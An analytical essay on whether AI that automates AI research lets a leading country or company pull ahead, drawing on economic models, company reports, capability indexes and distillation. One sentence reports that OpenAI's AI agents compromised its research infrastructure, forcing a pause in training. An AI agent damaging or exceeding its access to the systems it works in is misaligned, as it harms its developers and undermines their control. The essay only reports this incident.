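How much AI that does AI research widens a lead depends on whether extra research labour can replace extra experiments, which need compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, a company can largely make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input limits total research effort. In a simple formula that gives both inputs equal weight, raising research labour a hundredfold with fixed compute raises total effort about 30-fold if the elasticity is 2. If it is 0.5, total effort can never double, however much labour is added.

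Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes. The four companies seem to have done this, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58.

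A second version of the estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Frontier models grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily substitute researchers for it. The estimated elasticity of substitution between the two therefore drops to -0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier-scale experiments.

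So the same companies and years give opposite answers, depending on whether one assumes that research needs compute in general or experiments at the frontier. The data are too weak to settle it. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. No company publishes how much compute it uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the lower estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The higher estimate fell to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently.

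More efficient software might relieve the shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. Eth and Davidson point out that if anyone could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher could run experiments at that scale. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But frontier models use the more efficient software too, so the frontier advances along with the size of experiment a researcher can run. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, efficiency gains therefore don't increase the number of frontier experiments. Small experiments would overcome this limit only if AI became steadily better at using them to predict the results of large ones. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so its estimates don't bear on this dispute.

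Training time also limits the loop's speed, because each cycle takes at least as long as training a new generation of AI, which could be months. Eth and Davidson think developers would use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. They expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

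A shortage of compute for experiments would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but it would not necessarily help the follower. If experiments limit progress, the side with more chips can run more experiments, and the follower can't copy chips the way it can copy an idea. American firms, which have about seven times as much compute as Chinese firms, might then widen their lead slowly and steadily. If thinking can replace experiments, a follower with fewer chips but good AI has a better chance of keeping up, although it would still have fewer chips to run that AI on.

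### How much research AI already does

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

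People still choose OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results. AI agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but its supply of compute had grown too, so AI agents may not be the only cause. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these measures, with compute possibly becoming a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

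The agents have also slowed OpenAI down. After they compromised its research infrastructure in July, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. A leader usually runs into such problems before the follower does, and its lead shrinks while it deals with them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to its products and systems, and that each engineer produced about eight times as much code as a few years earlier. Anthropic says that AI able to design its own successor without help does not exist yet and is not inevitable.

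Producing eight times as much code may speed up research by much less than a factor of eight. If writing code used to take half of a researcher's time and now takes an eighth as long, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other half of the work remains. Some of the additional code may also be less useful than what engineers wrote when coding took longer. Thomas Kwa of METR arrives at a slightly higher figure. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's eightfold increase implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

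It is even harder to estimate how much a gain in researchers' productivity would speed up progress, since progress also depends on chips and experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed from AI assistance, or about a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) disputes this and guesses that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough. Because these estimates differ eightfold, we could infer little about the pace of progress from even a perfect measure of productivity.

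The productivity figures are unreliable. Anthropic's staff reported in one survey that they used Claude in 60 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive with it, but people are bad at judging their own productivity. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited in it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automated all of it.

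METR then studied the question inside the company between August and October 2026, using internal data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI, which mainly helped human researchers rather than replacing them. This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, because it comes from outsiders with access to internal data and measures progress instead of activity. But it covers a single company, and well-specified tasks are the ones on which AI is easiest to improve.

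Public measures disagree about whether AI progress has sped up. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that Anthropic's own capability index showed a new and faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Benjamin Todd suggests in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advanced mathematics. If so, both could be right, and AI would be improving faster at the skills most useful for AI research than at others.

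Progress can also accelerate for reasons unrelated to automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90 percent acceleration in Epoch's index, beginning in April 2024. That was around the arrival of reasoning models and long before agents did much of the companies' research. METR's comparison period at Anthropic begins at almost the same time, so the doubling METR found comes on top of most of that earlier acceleration.

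Many people inside the companies expect much more. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They claim that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. IFP notes that they give no specific evidence for this, but finds some empirical support for it. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have predicted full automation by 2028, and a simple forecast by METR is that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. IFP considers it much less clear how much full automation would speed up progress, and says it might only be enough to keep the present trend going.

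More data may not produce agreement. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, could not agree whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. They started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same evidence could fit both views. If the pace of progress doubled, someone who thinks compute is the limit could expect the gain to run out soon, while someone who expects an explosion could see the doubling as its beginning.

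Better measurements would narrow the range of estimates. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up real research, and propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. These include experiments that compare people working with and without AI, records of how researchers spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to compute and other capital instead of staff. For example, if a company's headcount fell while its progress continued, that would be better evidence of automation than a count of lines of code.

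Telling whether a lead is growing would require such figures for the follower too. Suppose a follower is six months behind and both sides have been moving at the same pace. If only the leader's pace doubles, after a year the lead will have grown to 18 months. If both double their pace at the same time, perhaps because the follower can use AI tools as good as the leader's, the lead will shrink to three months.

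## When a lead grows and when it fades between two rivals

Automated research is only one way for a lead in AI to grow. A country with better AI may also use it more widely, learn from that use, earn more and buy more chips. Meanwhile, its rival copies the leader's methods and builds its own data centres. Sytsma combines these forces in a mathematical model of two competing economies to find out when a lead fades and when it becomes a decisive economic advantage. The model covers income but leaves out military power.

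### The three gaps

The technology gap, x, is how much more productive the leader's technology is than the rival's. The deployment gap, z, is how much more AI labour the leader's economy uses, and the hardware gap, h, is how much more capacity the leader has to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the rival's. A gap of 0 means the two sides are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. When a gap doubles, the ratio is squared, so a threefold advantage becomes ninefold.

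Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

change in x = φ + λx·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)

change in z = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h, if z is larger)

change in h = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

Here y is the income gap, which depends on the other gaps. The remaining symbols are fixed numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes (if negative) or feeds on itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
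| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology gains from wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology speeds up deployment | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income speeds up the purchase of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
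| φ, ξ, ψ | A temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |

With a λ of −0.14, the follower's imitation and investment would halve a gap every five years if nothing else affected it. The head start lasts between three months and two years before fading. After that, only feedback widens or narrows the gaps.

In Sytsma's terms, hardware binds when the leader's advantage in deployment would otherwise exceed its advantage in hardware, and it is slack when the leader has hardware to spare. When hardware binds, the shortage limits deployment. The leader also learns only from AI that is running, so h replaces z in the first equation.

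If investment responds quickly, the income gap is x + z when hardware is slack and x + h when it is binding. If investment responds slowly, the gap is at first only 70 percent as large, because the leader has not yet built the extra factories and machines that its better technology would justify. When hardware is slack, slow investment can delay the growth of a lead but cannot stop it.

### Three ways for a gap to keep growing

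A positive λx is enough by itself to make a lead grow. The larger the technology gap, the faster it widens, for example because better AI does more of the leader's research. The follower need not fall further behind in time. If two sides stay 30 days apart on the same accelerating path, the technology gap between them still widens, and this model would also treat that gap as the cause of its own growth.

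A lead can also grow when λx is negative, if deployment and learning feed each other. Sytsma's "stable gap" case sets all three λ values at −0.15, so each gap would halve in under five years on its own. In this case β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With slack hardware, the technology gap loses 0.15x a year and gains 0.2z, so it grows if z is more than 0.75 times x. The deployment gap loses 0.15z and gains 0.4x, so it grows if z is less than about 2.7 times x. If z and x are equal, for instance, both gaps grow. The general condition is:

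βρ > λx·λz

In the example, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is well above 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225.

The result is different if hardware binds. The technology gap then grows only if h is more than 0.75 times x. But the hardware gap gains 0.05(x + h) from the leader's extra income and loses 0.15h, so it grows only if h is less than half of x. They can't both grow at once, and the lead fades. For reinvested income to sustain a lead, the model requires:

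βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so the follower does catch up, but very slowly. With these values, the gaps eventually halve only about once every 32 years.

Sytsma describes two other cases without self-improving technology, and in these the direction is the same whether or not hardware binds.

| Case | βρ | λx·λz | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Gaps in the long run if hardware binds |
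|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | 0.0005 | 0.06 | halve every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | 0.01 | 0.015 | halve every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | double every 4.5 years |

In the scaling wall case, the leader learns little from deploying AI and the follower catches up quickly. In the development flywheel case, the follower also catches up fairly quickly, and an AI agent is no more productive than a person. The lead grows anyway because β and ρ are both 0.9, close to the top of their ranges. If hardware were not a constraint, the gaps would double about every year. A hardware constraint slows this growth a lot but doesn't stop it, because the leader can use its extra income to buy the chips it needs.

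Nobody has measured β or ρ, so we can't tell which case is closest to reality. The loops may also be stronger together than apart. In a separate model of economic growth from *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), accumulating either data or capital alone produces only limited growth, but accumulating both produces growth without limit.

Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026 gives some idea of how reinvestment works. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also intends to set up its own data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its compute commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion, and describes self-improving AI as the company's core business plan. By the same account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, so investors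 have supplied far more of the money than the business has.

A leader that attracts investors can therefore buy hardware long before it earns the income to pay for it, which makes the loop faster than the model's μ suggests, but also riskier. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to honour its compute commitments while its customers can leave at any time. If a follower offered a cheaper model that was good enough, the leader could lose the income and still owe the money for the chips.

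### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values from the ranges above and followed each run for 20 years. The lead faded in about 20 percent of runs. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's. If the two economies start level, this means the leader grows about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years. Spending a tenth of the leader's income on hardware would then take ten times the follower's entire output.

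In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a factor of 100. After 20 years, the leader's income in these runs averaged only 1.3 times the follower's, so "divergence" in the model can mean quite a small lead.

A longer head start made the gaps larger but hardly changed how often they grew. With fast investment, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46 to 62 percent, while the share of leads that faded stayed between 20 and 22 percent. This is because, in the equations, doubling every gap at the start doubles every later gap but cannot turn a shrinking lead into a growing one. We therefore can't learn from the simulations whether a real lead has to reach a certain size before it compounds.

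Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware produced the gap in another 80 runs. The loop between deployment and learning produced it in only two, because deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage before the gap gets that large. In the shorter essay, Sytsma gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest runs took three years.

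Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. Under a policy called full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. The strong version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 11.5 percent of the runs with self-improving technology and 92.8 percent of the others, although the second figure comes from only about 80 runs. A milder policy, limiting the leader's sales in other countries, prevented the gap in at most 0.8 percent of the runs with self-improving technology and 19.3 percent of the others.

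Denial does so badly against self-improving technology partly because of how Sytsma defines it. The strong version lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx can be as high as 0.50. λx therefore usually stays positive, and when it does, the gap keeps growing whatever the follower does about chips. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would do better. The model also doesn't account for whether a country with a fifth of the leader's income could enforce such restrictions. Starting earlier helps in the self-improving runs, where early strong denial prevents about a quarter of hundredfold gaps. In the other runs, strong denial works about as well if it starts somewhat later.

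### Why these shares are not probabilities

Sytsma samples λx uniformly between −0.30 and 0.50, so 62.5 percent of runs use a positive value, which assumes that the technology gap reinforces itself. The lead always grows in those runs. A different range would have produced a different headline figure.

About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (roughly 78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did (between 5 and 6 percent), and more than half ended with the lead fading. Someone who gives self-improvement of this kind a 10 percent chance would therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13 percent of the time, compared with about half the time across all the runs.

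Even the 13 percent would not be a real probability, because the other ranges are also partly guesses. Sytsma says that β and ρ have no empirical precedent and warns against reading the results as forecasts. The shorter essay is less careful, citing the 40 to 60 percent of runs that reached a hundredfold gap as evidence that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". But nearly all those runs assume self-improving technology, and the main dispute is whether that assumption is exceptional.

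The upper limit for λx comes from a rough calculation. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research quadruples this rate for the leader, adding 4.2 a year. If half of that addition matters for technology in general, and the follower copies all but a quarter of the benefit, the limit is about 0.5.

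This looks like a mistake about what λx represents. The calculation gives an amount to add to the gap each year, but the model multiplies λx by the gap, so the yearly addition keeps growing. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Below that ratio, the gap grows more slowly in the model than the calculation implies, and above it the gap grows much faster.

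Some of the other assumptions make little difference. Sytsma found that lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1, or counting fiftyfold gaps instead of hundredfold ones, changed the results by about one percentage point or less.

### What the model leaves out

The model keeps λx constant for 20 years, however large the gap becomes. At a λx of 0.50, a technology gap of 0.25 (a ratio of about 1.3 to 1) would grow to roughly 5,500 through its own feedback alone, which is a ratio with more than 2,000 digits. Real technology would reach physical limits long before then.

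Sytsma accepts that the linear equations are only an approximation. A follower that is far behind has more to copy, so it may close the gap faster. If so, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would end up very large but finite.

A lead can also settle at a constant size. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that does some research of its own and closes a fixed share of the gap each month by copying. Suppose the leader gains 5 points of capability a month, while the follower gains 2 points from its own research and copies 10 percent of the gap. At a gap of 30 points, the follower gains 3 points from copying, for a total of 5, so the gap stays the same. A gap of any other size moves toward 30 points, because the follower copies more when the gap is larger and less when it is smaller.

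The follower in this example is six months behind but would need about nine months to catch up if the leader stopped, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. Gan uses figures from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which a follower six months behind would need a year, which implies that about 80 percent of its initial progress comes from copying. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months. Two followers with the same lag can therefore pose very different threats, depending on how much of their progress comes from their own work.

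Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly. If people still do most of the work, deploying more AI adds less to income. For example, if AI and people contribute equally, 10 percent more AI labour raises the total by only about 5 percent. Sytsma argues in an appendix that this weakens the feedback from deployment but does not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage, because the effect disappears as AI takes over most of the work.

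The reply works only if AI can substitute for people fairly well. If some human work is essential, so that the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the same formula implies instead that each addition of AI labour contributes less as the amount of AI grows. The leader's advantage in deployment would then add little to its income until its AI could do the remaining tasks.

The results also depend on AI working reliably and staying under control, so they leave out accidents that can make a leader lose time and income.

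The model has no third countries, and therefore no alliances, and the two sides do not trade in AI services. Sytsma acknowledges these omissions but argues that the central claim, that economic feedback can make a lead decisive, does not depend on any single assumption. That is a reasonable defence of the possibility, but it doesn't show how likely a decisive lead is, since alliances and trade could strengthen either side.

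Exchange between rivals can keep both of them improving. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a scenario in which no bloc could sustain self-improvement alone, but advances that spread between the leading blocs keep it going. In that scenario, a leader that cut off its rival would also slow itself down.

Treating technology as a single quantity may also hide lasting differences. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that AI developers improve more in the categories where they lag, but also have persistent strengths in particular categories. Two countries could have equally good AI on average while one stayed ahead in, say, robotics.

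### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson applies the same question to national economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he describes as speculative. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. After AGI, however, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth might keep speeding up.

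Suppose one economy is 50 percent larger than another and both grow at 3 percent a year. The smaller one is then about 14 years behind. If it is still 14 years behind once both economies double every two years, the larger one will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. When growth speeds up, a fixed lead in time becomes a much larger gap in income, as it does with capability. Davidson notes, however, that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

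Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. To be sure of outgrowing the rest, a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 percent to 8, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would be over 70 percent of the total. The precedent is weak, because Britain took four centuries and reached only 8 percent. A bloc could more plausibly pass half, since the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce about that much together.

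Leaving the world economy would be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson imagines that output might fall to a third of its previous level everywhere. But an economy that doubled every year would make up the loss in about 19 months. A leader that could recover so quickly without trade might negotiate trade terms that kept it ahead.

Davidson takes the objection about copying more seriously. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn a lot by selling their services abroad. Their AI might show a German manufacturer how to build advanced robots, and the robots and much of the know-how would then be in Germany. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block sales that would make the country richer in the short term. Davidson thinks the leading country probably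 could outgrow the others, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. The most likely version is a US-led alliance that extends existing chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that this effort might not be necessary, because copying by people does not speed up with the technology. By the time human engineers elsewhere had worked out how a new product was made, it would be obsolete. He added that spying would become harder once AI had replaced the people who knew the secrets. Davidson objected that copying should speed up as much as inventing does, since followers would use AI to copy.

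Kokotajlo had been thinking of followers without comparable AI, and Davidson of countries that had it or could buy it. Davidson then agreed that a follower six months behind in a very fast intelligence explosion might well be too slow at copying the leader. But he thought software progress would eventually reach its limits, and the follower would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If building the robots and factories took many more years, the follower could still catch up. Kokotajlo expected the industrial expansion to overlap with the software explosion, so the leader would already have more than half of the useful economy.

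How fast factories and robots can reproduce themselves is therefore crucial, especially for a single company. Davidson imagines a company that buys $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion, but Davidson expected a doubling to take about a year just after AGI. During the discussion, Davidson came to think this scenario more plausible, because the company would have much better AI by the end of a software explosion. Other companies could still get in the way. For example, ASML, the Dutch firm with a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, could refuse a bad deal and wait six months to deal with the second AI company.

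Even a country that had outgrown the rest might lose its lead when technology reached its limits and the others caught up. Davidson suggests the country could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. But a country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of those resources, unless being first gave it a large advantage. Other countries would also have a strong reason to stop it, and Davidson's argument sets aside the possibility that they would use force.

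## How quickly followers have caught up so far

Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed about how fast a follower could copy a leader after AGI. So far, followers have taken months to catch up. Epoch AI reports that every model to lead its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

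Most other measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which users can access only through a service the developer controls. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough estimate of the gap between China and the United States. The estimate is rough because some American companies also publish weights and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed.

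### The record from 2023 to 2026

Chinese developers started at a disadvantage. In October 2022, the American government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and a month later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues describe in *Beyond DeepSeek* how Chinese developers scrambled to respond, and how open-weight models quickly became central to their efforts.

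At first, open-weight models were far behind. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averages results on four tests, with the best result of each period set to 100. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, scored 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo's score in July 2024 with 86, but by then OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which scored 95.5. DeepSeek's V3 almost matched GPT-4o in December 2024. OpenAI had meanwhile moved on to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the followers had to catch up again.

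*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of each major open-weight release as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that uses the same scale throughout. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

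A lag measured on a single day depends on how recently the follower released something. Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day in a period. It found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months between January and May 2026. The four-month figure favors open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. A stricter test gives six months. That is probably closer to the truth, because the average difference in scores was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

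Government institutes have also measured the gap in cybersecurity specifically. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models 70 short tasks and has them attack simulated company networks without help. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and got about as far on the simulated networks as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, rated GLM-5.2 similar to a four-month-old closed model on cybersecurity and a six-month-old one overall.

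These tests did not show whether followers could match the large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April 2026. In May, Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In September, five months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's next model could also build complete cyberattack tools by itself.

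Epoch AI's estimate is slightly longer, at 6-7 months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models in October 2026 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. GLM-5.3 scored 160, Mythos Preview 165, and the best closed models of October 171 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) then found Moonshot's October model comparable to an Anthropic model from June, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held.

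| Date | Follower | Skills | Time behind | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | General | 71 days | Raschka |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | General | 130 days | Raschka |
| January–September 2025 | Open-weight models | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months | AISI |
| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | General | 4–6 months | Epoch AI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
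| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days | Raschka |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Barry |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days | Raschka |

The time lead has gone up and down without a clear trend. It may have shrunk in cybersecurity since 2025, while Epoch's general average rose by a month. Public models show no sign of a compounding lead, even though American developers had far more compute throughout. But because progress is faster than it was in 2023, the same time lead now means a larger capability gap.

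### What the figures miss

The most important omission is unreleased models, as Raschka and Epoch AI both acknowledge. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so it doesn't count in a comparison of publicly available models. The leader's internal models matter most for automated research, and very little about them is public.

Followers delay releases too. Moonshot was already selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), 12 days before it released the weights. By Raschka's method, the model was only 52 days behind on that date. Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights while it did safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). So the measured lag is too short only if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does.

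Followers also seem to do better on tests they can prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as making graphics and writing short reports. No model reliably met Epoch's standards, but Mantell and Stewart say open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not adapt its tests to get their best performance.

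Even two indexes from the same company, Artificial Analysis, can rank models differently. Kimi K3.1 Pro was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index Raschka used. Willison reports that it scored 55 on the company's main index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 warns against confusing them with the time a follower still needs to catch up. The two can differ a lot. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out, because GPT-4o had passed its level 71 days earlier. But by SemiAnalysis's scores, open-weight models took another five months to reach GPT-4o's level.

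### How capability spreads

Training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two consequences in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level with the compute it already has.

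Falling training costs spread old capabilities widely without closing the gap between leader and follower. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, and a year later an equally good one costs $25 million. A follower with $25 million can now train it, which is the access effect. But the leader's $100 million now pays for a model that would have cost $400 million the year before. A follower with a quarter of the leader's budget would stay a year behind for as long as costs kept falling at this rate.

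The access effect is easy to observe in models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip, which match frontier models from a year earlier or less, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But the best-known example of cheap training, DeepSeek's V3, is misleading because the stated cost of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

Followers learn methods from publications, and a product can show them that a method exists even if its maker publishes nothing. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained its first reasoning models in September 2024, but everyone could see that the approach worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model 130 days later and published its method. Publishing it helped other followers, but also American companies, which had more compute to apply it.

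Staff who change employers take know-how with them, which may be one reason American companies do not get far ahead of each other. In October 2026, the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within 3 points of each other on Epoch's index, or less than three months of progress. Hiring between countries is slower and harder to trace. The Next Web (2026) reports a Stanford University finding that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. That could reduce the country's supply of researchers, but it doesn't show that those scholars went to China instead.

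Open weights are the quickest way for followers to catch up, because they get a finished model and can build on it immediately. In 2023, this mostly meant that other developers could use Meta's models. Now that the best open weights are Chinese, they help American companies and third countries more than China's leading developers.

### Distillation

DeepSeek's paper on R1 shows how well distillation can work. DeepSeek tried two ways of improving a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its successes, raised its score on a mathematics competition to 47 percent. Distillation, in which the original model was instead trained on answers from R1, raised the score to 73 percent with much less compute.

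A follower can copy skills this way if the stronger model's answers demonstrate them. It gets no chips, weights or explanation of how the leader trained the model. It also can't copy from a model the leader keeps private, and it learns less if the leader hides the model's reasoning. DeepSeek concluded in its paper that going beyond the frontier would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

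A follower that only distils will stay behind, because it has to wait for each release, collect the new model's answers and then train on them. But it could use distillation to get close and then improve its own model without the leader's. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, it does not need a better model to learn from and could overtake the leader. To stay ahead, it would need its own research and compute.

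In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) alleged that distillation is the core of six Chinese companies' strategy, not just a supplement to their own research. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

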